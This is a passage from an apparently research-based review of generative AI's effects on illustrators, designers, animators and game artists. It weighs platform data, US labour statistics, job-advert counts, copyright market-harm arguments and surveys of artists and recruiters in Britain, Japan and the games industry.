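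Illustrators use Pixiv to find subscribers and clients for paid requests, so a loss of attention there could reduce commissions later, even though bookmarks aren't income. The five months of data from Mihuashi would not show such a later drop.

Artists may also post less because they object to AI training. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin studied the art site DeviantArt, which added an image generator in November 2022 and made its members' work available for training by default. Digital artists then published 21% fewer works relative to craft artists. Kim and colleagues think such estimates are too high for the average artist because Lin's sample consists of prominent, long-active ones. On Pixiv, the most prolific 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the least prolific half posted 7% more.

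The Mihuashi result is also the oldest and may be out of date. Zhang and colleagues attribute the established artists' success partly to the fact that AI in 2022 could not make small changes when a client asked for them. Current image tools do this much better, and they can keep a character recognisable across several pictures. Clients who care about the artist's effort will still have a reason to pay an artist, but those who only want a picture of their character now have less need for one.

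### Market harm in copyright law

The losses on the stock site matter in court because AI companies trained their models on artists' pictures, often without permission. US law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the original's market or value. The last factor is often the most important and depends largely on whether the new product substitutes for the original.

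Goldberg and Lam conclude that AI pictures substitute for pictures made without AI and reduce their commercial value, which supports the artists' side on the fourth factor of fair use. But the AI pictures were slightly less similar to a market's older pictures than new work usually was, which may help AI companies argue that they aren't merely copying. Goldberg and Lam acknowledge that a similarity score doesn't translate directly into a legal test. They don't support a ban on AI pictures, and say their results may justify some compensation for the owners of training data.

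Market dilution is a related theory that a flood of competing works can harm a market even if none of them copies a particular original. According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit over AI training, thought this theory could decide such cases but found no evidence for it in that one.

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. Books in which a detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI made up 20% of the titles and 11% of the revenue. Among books with no detected AI text, revenue per book in the first months after release fell in seven of eight genres between 2023 and 2025. It rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, the genre AI reached last.

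The losses were largest in genres with many titles on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, where readers draw on a shared pool of books much as subscribers to a stock site choose from one catalogue. The study is observational, though, and a genre can lose popularity for other reasons. It also found a 19-fold increase in the number of books selling but only a 9-fold increase in revenue. These figures are hard to interpret because the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so the number of titles was bound to grow quickly from a low start.

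Goldberg and Lam suggest that stronger copyright protection might slow the influx of AI pictures by making them more expensive to produce. But it wouldn't necessarily protect artists' sales. In a model by Luo and colleagues, when creators are paid for training data, the weaker creator can earn income from those payments but sell no work.

The existing studies also compare markets with and without AI works, while the fourth fair use factor concerns the effect of the copying itself. A model trained only on licensed photographs could still produce millions of pictures of tennis balls. To measure the harm from unlicensed training, researchers would have to estimate how many fewer pictures the licensed model would have made, or how much worse they would have been.

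## Payroll, household and job-advert data

Freelance platforms and stock libraries cover only part of the market for pictures. Most American graphic designers have an employer, and a freelancer who loses logo jobs on Upwork may find a salaried post or clients elsewhere. If AI image tools have reduced overall demand for artists, the losses should also appear in national figures for jobs, pay and job adverts. Those figures cover many more people than the platform studies but describe artists much less precisely.

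### Whom the statistics count

American statisticians count workers in two main ways. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers how many people are on their payroll in each occupation and what those people are paid, so this survey leaves out the self-employed. The Census Bureau asks households about their members' work, so its survey includes freelancers.

Payroll figures cover some kinds of artist much better than others. Employers had 214,260 graphic designers on payroll in May 2024, about four-fifths of the Bureau's total for the occupation, according to Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), which compiles official data. For special effects artists and animators, art directors, and fine artists, the payroll share is only about 40%. The official system groups illustrators with painters and sculptors under "fine artists", so gains for sculptors could mask losses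 for book illustrators.

Household surveys include freelancers but reach very few artists. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, note that the government's monthly household survey covers 44,000 to 51,000 employed people. About one US job in 3,300 belongs to a special effects artist or animator, so the survey should reach about 15 of them a month. The Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey is far larger, but it records only a person's main occupation, so a barista who also draws portraits is counted as a barista even if she loses every commission.

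### Artists' pay, jobs and hours since ChatGPT

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) uses both kinds of survey to look for effects of AI between 2017 and 2024. The paper, which appeared in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, compares artistic occupations that are more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, before and after ChatGPT's release. Exposure covers only tasks that a language model could perform or help with. In a Gallup article, *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis gives exposure scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, 0.50 for art directors, 0.27 for craft artists and 0.04 for dancers.

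The method is an event study, a form of difference-in-differences that gives a separate estimate for each year. Each estimate, β, is the change in the logarithm of pay, jobs or hours for occupations with an exposure score of 1, relative to those with a score of 0. If β for pay were −0.10 in 2023, animators' pay would have fallen by about 5% relative to dancers', because animators' exposure score is 0.50 higher.

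The earnings estimates are close to zero, and a few are slightly positive. In the American Community Survey, artists in more exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, but some of that gain had faded by 2024. The employment estimates vary with the method. Some show modestly weaker job growth in the more exposed occupations in 2023, and the pandemic may explain part of the difference. Dancers and actors, who have low exposure scores, lost a lot of work when theatres closed, and their recovery would make growth elsewhere in the arts look weak by comparison.

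Hours changed more clearly than pay or employment. Artists in more exposed occupations worked longer hours from 2022 and still did in 2024, possibly because they were trying out more versions of each piece for the same money. But ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, too late to explain a rise that year, and the exposure index doesn't cover the image tools that came out earlier in 2022.

Makridis says in *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) that the standard errors were high and that the research covers only the early days of generative AI. Estimates this imprecise could easily miss a fall in earnings of a few per cent, similar to the one Hui and colleagues estimated for designers on Upwork.

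Makridis also used Gallup's surveys of employees from 2023 to 2025. About one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall, and artists were especially likely to use it to generate ideas. The surveys cover artists' own use of AI, so they don't measure how many clients have stopped hiring artists because they now make their own pictures.

### Why a language-model score may misrank illustrators

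The study's main weakness is that its exposure scores are for language models. Illustrators spend most of the day drawing, which the language models of early 2023 couldn't do, and a little of it writing emails, which they could. A low score for illustrators would fairly describe ChatGPT's effect on their work but understate Midjourney's.

An index that ranks visual artists too low can blur the results or even reverse them. Suppose composers' pay holds steady while image tools cut illustrators' pay by 6%. If the index ranks composers as highly exposed and illustrators as barely exposed, the more exposed group appears to have gained about 6% relative to the less exposed group, although AI's only effect was to lower pay. Some of the scores look sensible for image tools, such as the fairly high ones for animators and art directors, so the bias may be small. Testing this would require a separate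 index for image generators.

The same problem affects the work of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which in August 2026 began sorting occupations into four levels of AI exposure, based partly on the index Makridis used. The Bureau warns on its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* page that most of its sources leave out image and video generation and that the theoretical ones assume AI abilities from no later than mid-2023.

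### The latest figures for designers and animators

Makridis's data end in 2024. The number of graphic designers on US payrolls then fell by 7.7%, from 214,260 in May 2024 to 197,830 in May 2025. Over the same period, total employment rose by 0.8%, while employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau considers exposed to AI fell by only 0.2%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). The one-year change for graphic designers is imprecise because the Bureau combines three years of survey responses in each estimate, and smaller advertising budgets or a wave of mergers could have caused part of the drop.

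Graphic designers' median pay rose by 2.7% to $62,960, roughly in line with inflation. The median can rise even if nobody's salary changes. If all the lost jobs had been among the lowest-paid, for example, the new median would be at about the old 54th percentile. Autor and Thompson would also expect median pay to rise and employment to fall if AI took over the simpler tasks.

Special effects artists and animators earned a median of $102,030 in May 2025, up from $99,800, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the decade to 2025 their pay rose by 17.4% after inflation, while graphic designers' pay fell by 1.2%. But the number of animators is shrinking too. The table shows recent rounds of the Bureau's ten-year projections, which include the self-employed. The figures for 2022–32 are the national totals listed on O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends* page.

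| Occupation and round | Jobs at the start | Jobs ten years later | Change | Openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers, 2022–32 | 270,900 | 279,800 | +3% | 22,800 |
| Graphic designers, 2024–34 | 265,900 | 271,500 | +2% | 20,000 |
| Special effects artists and animators, 2024–34 | 57,100 | 58,000 | +2% | 5,000 |
| Special effects artists and animators, 2025–35 | 51,900 | 51,800 | 0% | 4,200 |

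The Bureau projects that jobs for art and design workers as a whole will grow 1% from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3.5% for all jobs. Graphic designers lost 16,430 payroll jobs in a single year, almost three times the 5,600 jobs that the Bureau's previous projections showed them gaining over ten years.

The Bureau now expects 6,200 fewer animators at the end of the projection decade than it did a year earlier. The lower starting point accounts for 5,200 of that difference, and the change in the growth rate accounts for the rest. About half of the 5,200 were self-employed. That half is uncertain because the Bureau counts self-employed people with the monthly household survey, which reaches very few animators. Software publishers, including game publishers, employed about 8% of the 57,100 animators in 2024 and 7% of the 51,900 in 2025, a drop from roughly 4,600 jobs to 3,600. Because the percentages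 are rounded, the true loss could be anywhere from 400 to 1,500.

### How the Bureau allows for AI

According to *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics use exposure scores to choose which occupations to research. They don't convert the scores into job losses with a formula. Instead, they work through a large table of occupations and industries, and record a factor wherever they expect a change in how many people an industry needs in an occupation. AI could therefore reduce animators' share of jobs at software publishers without changing it at film companies. The projected total for animators also depends on how fast each industry grows.

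According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, research for the 2025–35 projections covered image and video generation as well as language models. Arts, design and media was among the occupational groups where staff made the most changes, though some changes only adjusted or removed older assumptions. The Bureau expects demand for games, films and television to support animators' employment, and AI to speed up some of their tasks and perhaps reduce demand for animators.

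The Bureau's staff adjust a projection only when they find convincing evidence, and otherwise assume that technology will progress at its historical pace. This has usually been a good rule, because businesses tend to take longer than technologists expect to reorganise around a new tool. It's harder to defend for image-making, since image tools went from a novelty to producing billions of images a week in about four years. The Bureau acknowledges that its methods are "not designed for extremely rapid structural change".

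A projection of no change therefore doesn't mean the Bureau has concluded that AI won't affect animators. Between the two rounds, projected growth for animators fell from 1.6% to slightly below zero, while projected growth for all jobs rose from 3.1% to 3.5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) release advises readers to focus on the direction and relative size of changes, so the exact projected loss of 100 animators by 2035 means little.

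The 4,200 openings a year mostly come from people leaving the occupation, and the Bureau assumes that employers will replace them. A studio that shrinks its art team by not replacing people who resign would create fewer openings.

### Young workers on company payrolls

The best evidence that employers have cut back on beginners comes from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to September 2025. Their sample includes at least 250,000 people aged 22 to 25 each month, far more than any household survey.

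From late 2022 to September 2025, employment of these young workers fell by 6% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while that of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6% to 9%. The researchers also compared workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, because firms that employ many young people in exposed jobs might have had a bad few years. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs still fell by 16% relative to the least exposed. Salaries hardly changed, which fits the view that employers respond first by hiring less.

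Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sorted occupations by how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Entry-level employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model and grew where they mostly use it to learn or improve their own work.

The paper individually examines occupations such as software developers, customer service agents, stock clerks and health aides, but no artistic ones. Its exposure scores again come from language models, and conversations with Claude would not show an art director replacing a junior's sketches with Midjourney pictures. The data also exclude part-time employees and freelancers. Many employers seem to have stopped hiring junior programmers, which makes it plausible that studios have done the same with junior concept artists, but the paper contains no measurement for artists.

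*AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) uses payroll-based census data for 2018 to 2024 on industries closer to creative work: film and sound recording, broadcasting, and publishing, which includes software. After late 2022, employment in these industries fell while the average for other industries rose. Before late 2022, a rise in adverts for people with AI skills tended to go with steady or growing employment. Afterwards, the link was weak or negative for the youngest workers, women and people without a degree, and remained positive mainly for men, graduates and people in mid-career.

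The researchers don't claim that AI caused any of this. The Hollywood strikes of 2023 also reduced film work, and the data cover whole industries, so an accountant at a film company counts as much as an animator. The researchers left out design firms because the official categories group them with law firms and consultancies.

Evidence from Denmark is also a reason for caution. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked workers' answers about chatbots to official records and found no effect on earnings or hours. The review also notes that occupations exposed to AI tend to be more sensitive to the economic cycle, so a slowdown can look like an effect of AI. The within-firm comparison in the ADP study partly addresses this problem, but a struggling firm may still cut junior programmers before junior nurses.

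### Three counts of job adverts

Job adverts are more up to date than official statistics and name specific jobs, but three recent studies of them seem to conflict. A study on the website Bloomberry found that adverts for computer graphic artists had collapsed. *New Research Shows AI is Increasing* (2025), a press release for a study by the British research centre Creative PEC, said that AI was increasing demand for creativity. Adobe's *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026) reported that creative hiring was up.

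| | Bloomberry | Creative PEC | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | About 180 million, worldwide | 168 million, UK | About 53,000 in two batches, US |
| Period | January–October 2025 compared with 2024 | 2016 to 2024 | September 2025 and April 2026 |
| Jobs covered | 650 job titles | All jobs, searched for creative and AI skills | Creative professionals, such as designers, photographers and animators |
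| Main result | Computer graphic artists −33%, all adverts −8% | Demand for AI skills and for creativity increasingly go together | Creative adverts +8% |
| Interest | Its data supplier sells job-advert data to financial firms | Publicly funded, with a mission to support the creative industries | Sells design software with AI features |

Bloomberry's "computer graphic artists" category covers technical artists, 3D artists and visual effects artists. Adverts for them had already fallen by 12% in 2024, which brings the fall over two years to about 41%. Graphic designers and creative directors did much better. Bloomberry concludes that AI is doing more harm to artists who execute ideas than to those who direct the work.

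The pattern doesn't match what image generators can do. They are best at single flat pictures and worst at 3D models that work in a game, so graphic designers should have lost more adverts than 3D artists. A slump in games and film is a more natural explanation for the fall in 3D work, though studios may also be holding back in the hope that AI will soon do that work. Large falls also happen for reasons unrelated to AI. Bloomberry found that adverts for corporate compliance specialists fell by 29%, and attributes this to weaker enforcement of regulations in the US. Chance alone will also produce large falls for some of the 650 job titles in any one year, although two years of decline in a row make that explanation less likely.

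Creative PEC researchers searched job adverts for words related to creativity and to AI. They found that since ChatGPT's release, places where employers want one have increasingly wanted the other. In the press release, co-author Hasan Bakhshi says AI's net effect on demand for creative skills has been positive. But the study didn't count artists' jobs, and demand for creative skills can rise while demand for artists falls. Suppose a city's adverts for illustrators fall from 100 to 50 while adverts for marketing assistants with "creative flair and AI skills" rise from 10 to 200. Demand for creativity and AI skills would rise together even though adverts for illustrators had halved.

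Adobe's figure is the weakest of the three. It rests on an increase from about 10,500 adverts to 11,300, and Adobe changed its data source in between. The September batch came from the job site Indeed and two portfolio sites, Behance and Dribbble. A policy change at Indeed forced Adobe to take the April batch from Revelio Labs. If the new source captured slightly more of the market, that alone could produce the gain of 800 adverts. The two batches also come from different seasons, and a single comparison can't separate a trend from a yearly hiring cycle.

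In Adobe's study, adverts that asked for AI skills rose from 10% to 15% of the total, or from about 1,050 to 1,700. That accounts for roughly four-fifths of the overall increase in adverts. Medium-sized and large employers' share rose from 64% to 69%, which implies that adverts from small employers fell by about 7%. Dropping the two portfolio sites could explain this fall if small clients use those sites more. In the same month, Adobe also published the compilation of official data with the 7.7% fall in graphic designers' payroll jobs. Adobe cautions that its advert study covers six months and doesn't predict long-term employment.

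All three results can be accurate because they cover different jobs, places and periods. Bloomberry's data end in October 2025, soon after Adobe's begin. If adverts for a type of artist fell by 33% and then rose by 8%, they would still be 28% below their original level, but Adobe's count would show only the rise.

### Why adverts aren't hires

Adverts usually change much more than employment. Suppose a studio has 100 artists, loses 20 each year and normally posts 20 adverts to replace them. If it posts 13 one year, its adverts fall by 35% but its art team shrinks by only 7%. The one-third fall that Bloomberry reported in adverts for 3D and effects artists is therefore compatible with the 9% fall that the Bureau reported in the number of special effects artists and animators, although Bloomberry's figure is global.

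An employer can also advertise as many design jobs as last year while laying designers off, or advertise jobs that it never fills. Bloomberry acknowledges that some adverts are for "ghost jobs" but argues that this matters little when comparing job titles. That holds only if the share of ghost jobs stays similar across occupations and years. One advert can lead to five hires, or to a contract that ends when the game ships.

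Much of artists' work is never advertised. Bloomberry collected its adverts from companies' own websites, and people don't post requests for a book cover or a character portrait there. When a game studio sends its 3D work to an outside art studio, its own adverts for artists fall, even though artists elsewhere are doing the same work.

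## Surveys of artists, developers and recruiters

Much of artists' work never appears in job adverts or on payrolls, but artists usually notice when they lose a client. Researchers can ask them about this, and can ask developers and recruiters what has changed at their companies. Most surveys of artists rely on volunteers, though, and people who have lost work have more reason to volunteer. Respondents also know much more about how their income changed than about why.

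### Professional artists who avoid AI

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 35 through a convention and personal contacts. The other 343 came from online communities and had to show evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio, before answering. More than half lived in the United States, and three-quarters made their living mainly from art.

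About 85% of these artists never use generative AI at work, and 92% strongly dislike it. But 70% come across AI images in their work at least once a week, often because a client sends one. Most of the artists also believe that AI has harmed their careers.

| Aspect of career | Artists who said AI had harmed it |
|---|---|
| Opportunities to earn | 90% |
| Career growth | 77% |
| Job security or stability of clients | 75% |
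| Sustainability of career | 74% |
| Future of career | 61% |
| Income | 54% |

When asked about income, 43% of respondents chose the neutral answer, so many artists who see fewer opportunities haven't yet earned less. An illustrator with commissions booked months ahead, for example, could see enquiries fall before income does. In a separate question, 61% reported disruption to their employment or business. One art director and concept artist had been fired, while an illustrator who also makes traditional prints said AI had brought in more customers who wanted handmade work.

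The portfolio check screened out impostors but did not make the sample representative. Jiang and colleagues warn that presenting the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with strong and negative views. The first author, a professional illustrator, also asked people in their network to share the invitation on social media. Artists who use AI quietly and are happy with it had little reason to fill in an unpaid questionnaire.

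Other samples are very different. About a quarter of the artists in the Gallup surveys that Makridis used were frequent AI users. In Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), most of nearly 2,000 creatives in the US, UK and Japan were neither enthusiasts nor opponents. Adobe sells AI tools and its sample includes non-professionals, so its survey isn't a neutral benchmark either. The 54% is best read as describing artists who refuse AI. It can't show whether artists who adopted the tools gained work, perhaps at the expense of those who didn't.

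The comments also show that pressure to use AI depends on who is paying. Artists whose bosses encouraged AI tended to be employees, while those discouraged from using it were mostly freelancers or people who deal directly with clients. One illustrator said that publishers enforce bans on AI while advertisers are more relaxed. A third of respondents reported shorter deadlines, and 65% had seen no change.

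### Lost commissions in Britain

In a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, which represents British illustrators, 46% of the 549 respondents had lost work because a client chose AI, according to Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, an article on a Brazilian comics site. The article gives the rise since 2025 as 14%. This must mean 14 percentage points, from 32%, because MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* reports that a third of illustrators had lost commissions by the time of an earlier report from British creators' groups.

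More than 60% of respondents had received a brief or mood board made with generative AI, and clients had hired 36% to copy an AI-generated picture. Comic artists reported both lost jobs and paid work redrawing AI art. Some of Hasan's freelancers described similar leftover jobs, in which the client uses AI and also hires an artist. The illustrator still gets paid, but someone else has already chosen the composition, and the job may take fewer hours than an original picture.

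The Association of Illustrators recruited respondents through an open call, *AI and the Future of Illustration*. The invitation welcomed people whom AI hadn't affected, but it also said the results would support campaigning and talks with the government, so illustrators who had lost commissions to AI had more reason to answer.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share p of all illustrators has lost work, and those people are r times as likely to answer as everyone else. The share in the survey will be

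s = rp / (rp + 1 − p), so p = s / (s + r(1 − s)).

| How much likelier people with a loss are to answer | True share in 2025 | True share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 32% | 46% |
| Twice as likely | 19% | 30% |
| Three times as likely | 14% | 22% |
| Five times as likely | 9% | 15% |

The increase in reported losses seems more reliable than the level in any one year, since it appears in every row. But if people with a loss were twice as likely as others to answer in 2025 and three times as likely in 2026, when AI had become a more contentious political issue, the true share would have risen only from 19% to 22%. The survey also misses some losses, because illustrators who lost so much work that they left the profession are less likely to see the invitation, and some clients switch to AI without telling the illustrator.

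The 46% doesn't measure how much work has been lost, because losing a single book cover counts as much as losing a main client. ZURB's *The 21 who feel paid and what they have in common* gives some idea of severity from another survey of illustrators. About 60% said AI had affected their work or income in the past year, but only a third of those, or 20% of the total, said the effect was significant.

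More than half of the British illustrators also said their income had fallen in the past 12 months. This is weak evidence about AI, because artists' incomes were falling long before image generators existed. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that British visual artists' median self-employed income fell by 47.5% after inflation between 2010 and 2023, to £12,500, which is equivalent to a steady decline of nearly 5% a year.

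The Association of Photographers (AOP) in Britain has about 3,000 professional members, and a fifth of them answered its January 2026 survey, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. Of those, 58% said they had lost commissioned work to AI, the same share as a year earlier, while the average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900. Because only a fifth responded, the true share among all members could be anywhere from 12%, if no other members had lost work, to 92%, if all of them had.

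The average loss needs even more care. If nine photographers lose £10,000 each and a tenth loses £250,000, the average is £34,000, although nobody lost close to that amount. Photographers also have to estimate what clients would have paid for jobs that never happened. In *Brave New World?* (2026), AOP states that members' income is "down by 142%", but income from sales can't fall by more than 100%. The 142% is the increase in the average reported loss.

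### Losses so far and fears for the future in Japan

The largest survey of artists comes from the Freelance League of Japan, which collected 24,991 responses online in October 2025. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”* that 71.3% of respondents draw for a living, mostly as illustrators and manga artists. Nearly 89% thought generative AI was a serious threat to their livelihood, but only about 12% said it had reduced their earnings.

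The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* breaks down the 12%: 9.3% of respondents had lost between 10% and 50% of their income, and 2.7% had lost more than half. These brackets allow a rough estimate of the total loss. If everybody had started with the same income and nobody else's had changed, the loss across all respondents would lie between

0.093 × 10% + 0.027 × 50% ≈ 2.3%

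and

0.093 × 50% + 0.027 × 100% ≈ 7.4%.

Hui and colleagues estimated a 5.2% fall for designers on Upwork, which is in the middle of this range. The match may be a coincidence, because the Japanese figure depends on what creators believe about the cause and leaves out any gains. The comparison still suggests that a small group can have severe losses even when the average loss is a few per cent.

A later survey by the newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association covered about 300 visual creators in March and April 2026. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22% had lost income to AI in the past year, 9% had gained and 49% saw no change. Sales fell by half or more for a fifth of those who lost income, or about 4% of the whole sample. The difference between the earlier survey's 12% and this survey's 22% isn't reliable evidence of a trend, because the two surveys reached different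 people and the larger one included creators who don't make pictures.

The Nikkei survey is more informative about causes. The most common explanation for lower income was that companies had replaced orders with AI (40%), while 24% blamed competitors who use it. These match the two forms of substitution in the economic models, in which clients make their own pictures or artists who use AI win the jobs. Clients' decisions seem to matter more, although an artist can't always tell which of the two has happened.

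The Japanese surveys and Jiang and colleagues' study all show a gap between losses that people have already had and their wider worries.

| Respondents | Own income already lower because of AI | Wider worry |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese freelancers, October 2025 | 12% | 89% see a serious threat to their livelihood |
| Japanese visual creators, spring 2026 | 22% | 49% expect their income to fall further within three years |
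| Artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues | 54% | 90% see fewer opportunities to earn |

British creative workers were also more pessimistic about the effects they predicted than about those they had experienced, according to QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Key Findings*.

Part of the gap arises because people know about their own losses firsthand but also hear about other people's. If an illustrator loses a big contract to AI and 100 colleagues read about it online, only that illustrator can report a loss, but all 101 can report that AI is taking illustrators' work. Answers about one's own income are therefore better for counting losses. Answers about the future may still be informative, because artists hear about smaller budgets and cancelled projects before their income falls. Checking these forecasts would require asking the same people again a year later.

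Attitudes also depend on the job. Unseen Japan's *20% of Japan's Manga Artists and Illustrators Say AI Has Cut Their Income* cites a survey by the Japan Illustration Association in which 76% of manga artists and 59% of illustrators disliked AI, while web and graphic designers tended to find it useful. A web designer can treat making a background picture as a chore, but images are most of what an illustrator sells.

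### How game developers use and view AI

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual industry event, surveyed over 2,300 people for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). Respondents included marketers, executives and investors as well as developers, and 54% lived in the United States. Visual and technical artists made up 16% of respondents, or about 370 people.

About 36% of respondents used generative AI tools at work. GDC asked only those users what they did with the tools, so its percentages for individual uses are shares of AI users, not of all respondents.

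| Use | Among AI users | Among all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Research or brainstorming | 81% | 29% |
| Code assistance | 47% | 17% |
| Prototyping | 35% | 13% |
| Making assets | 19% | 7% |

The 13% figure for prototyping is the survey's closest measure of AI placeholder art, but it also includes other uses, such as a programmer asking ChatGPT for a quick jumping mechanic. Only 17% of AI users, or about 6% of respondents, used Midjourney, the most popular image tool in the survey. People may also under-report their AI use. One game designer told GDC that they don't tell anyone how they use AI because they fear a backlash.

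Visual and technical artists had the worst opinion of AI of the main professions, with 64% calling its effect on the industry negative, compared with 52% of all respondents. The sample included about 370 artists, so the 64% has a margin of error of about five points. The question was about the whole industry, and people who objected to the tools also cited energy use and unlicensed training data, so even an artist whose own job was safe could have called the effect negative.

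In GDC's surveys, 18% of all respondents had a negative view of generative AI in 2024, and 30% did in 2025. GDC advises against comparing years because it changed the survey, but the change probably doesn't explain the rise, since GDC made more effort to include executives and business staff, who like AI better than artists do.

Japanese figures for AI use are much higher. CESA, the trade association that organises the Tokyo Game Show, found in its 2026 survey that over 85% of Japanese developers use generative AI, up from 51% in 2025. "Developers" appears to mean companies. The 2025 figure came from 54 companies, according to Automaton West's *Over 50% of Japanese game companies use AI in development*, and CESA had sent its questions to 198, according to Alex Mateo's *CESA Report*. If a similar number answered in 2026, the increase amounts to about 18 companies.

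CESA's 85% is a share of companies, so a studio with 500 employees counts as a user even if only its marketing team has tried ChatGPT. That figure is therefore better compared with the 52% of GDC's respondents who said that someone at their company uses AI than with the 36% who use it themselves. The gap is still large, and Japanese companies also seem more willing to use AI for art. In CESA's 2025 survey, their most common use was making images such as characters, while asset creation was well down GDC's list.

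In a 2026 industry survey, 61% of European game developers feared pressure to work faster because of AI, and 35% feared losing their job or seeing demand for their work fall, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. These fears are closely related for salaried artists. If each artist in a team of ten has to produce 25% more pictures, eight people can match the team's previous output, and the studio may not replace the next two who leave.

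### The reasons studios give for layoffs

In GDC's survey, 17% of respondents had been laid off in the past 12 months and another 11% in the year before that. GDC asked people affected by layoffs which reasons their company had given, and each could choose up to three.

| Reason the company gave | Share of people who chose it |
|---|---|
| Restructuring | 43% |
| Budget cuts | 38% |
| Market conditions | 38% |
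| Cancelled project | 32% |
| Change of strategy | 31% |
| Automation or AI | 6% |

The shares for all the options add up to 219%, so people chose about 2.2 reasons on average. Automation was a reason for 6% of people, but it made up less than 3% of all the reasons chosen. The figures cover every profession, so the share for artists could be higher or lower.

The reason an employer gives for job cuts may differ from the actual cause. "Restructuring" explains little, because a studio that closes its concept art team after its art director starts using Midjourney can truthfully call that restructuring. Companies can also overstate or understate AI's role. A listed publisher may attribute job cuts to AI because investors like to hear about efficiency, while a studio whose players hate AI art has good reason to leave AI out of the announcement.

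Some reasons for layoffs are easier to believe because staff can check them. A team knows whether its game was cancelled, and 32% of affected people chose that reason. Even if companies admitted only one in three cases in which AI was a reason, AI would have played a part for 18% of affected people, well below the share for cancelled projects. It's therefore unlikely that AI doing people's work caused most of the industry's recent layoffs.

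AI can also lead to job losses without doing anyone's work. In GDC's open comments, a programmer in India blamed layoffs partly on investors who want quick returns to put into generative AI. An artist who loses a job this way would be told the reason was budget cuts. These losses could reverse if investors lost interest in AI, whereas a studio that has replaced its concept artists with AI may never rehire them.

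The layoff figures also miss any job that a studio decided not to advertise. GDC's small sample of about 50 students gives some idea of the problem, with 74% worried about their prospects. The students mentioned the lack of entry-level jobs, competition from experienced people who had been laid off, and AI. Laid-off veterans could take junior jobs that would otherwise go to beginners even at studios that don't use AI, which makes it harder to attribute the shortage to AI.

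### What recruiters in Japan report

In September 2026, the agency Hiraku Agent published a survey of about 1,008 people who handle recruitment in Japan's game industry (Amber V, 2026, *Background and prop artists, assistant programmers cited as game industry jobs*). The recruiters named jobs for which openings had fallen because of AI and jobs for which demand was growing.

| Fewer openings because of AI | Share of recruiters | Growing demand | Share of recruiters |
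|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler art, such as backgrounds and props | 44.6% | Senior art directors who can correct and direct AI output | 45.9% |
| Assistant programmers | 37.2% | AI engineers and technical artists who build AI into production | 44.1% |
| Testers | 28.8% | Creators who use AI to produce work quickly | 34.6% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that AI has reduced openings for junior game artists. It also fits Autor and Thompson's account of expertise, in which a tool that does the simpler drawing helps directors and hurts beginners.

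The percentages for background artists and art directors are similar, but they are shares of recruiters, not jobs, so losses could still exceed gains. Suppose each of 100 recruiters works for a different studio. If 45 studios each hire two fewer background artists and 46 each hire one more art director, the industry loses 90 openings and gains 46. A net loss is plausible because a game needs many props but only a few people to approve them. The beginners who would have filled the 90 openings also wouldn't be qualified for the 46 senior jobs.

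The recruiters know how many openings their company has, but their view of why that number fell is less reliable, because several things may have reduced it. Automaton West's *Japanese game companies’ hiring power has suddenly declined* reports that Silicon Studio, which recruits for major Japanese developers, had already seen its recruitment revenue fall sharply by early 2025 because game companies were hiring much less. A studio short of money would probably cut junior jobs first, with or without AI. The question asked which openings had fallen as a result of AI, so recruiters may have attributed the whole slump to it.

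The survey also shows that employers increasingly want AI skills. Among the recruiters, 34.1% called candidates' AI skills highly important in recent hiring and 57.0% called them somewhat important. Willingness to learn technologies such as AI ranked second among the qualities employers look for, at 30.8%, just behind experience and skills at 32.9%. This willingness wasn't in the top three in Hiraku Agent's 2024 survey.

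Most artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey never use AI. A portfolio made entirely by hand can count against an illustrator at a Japanese game studio, but it can help the same person win a book commission. One of the surveyed artists, a scientific illustrator and concept artist, said that art directors blacklist illustrators caught using AI. In the Nikkei survey, 24% of creators reported clients who asked for proof that they hadn't used it.

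## AI placeholder art in game prototyping and the hiring of artists

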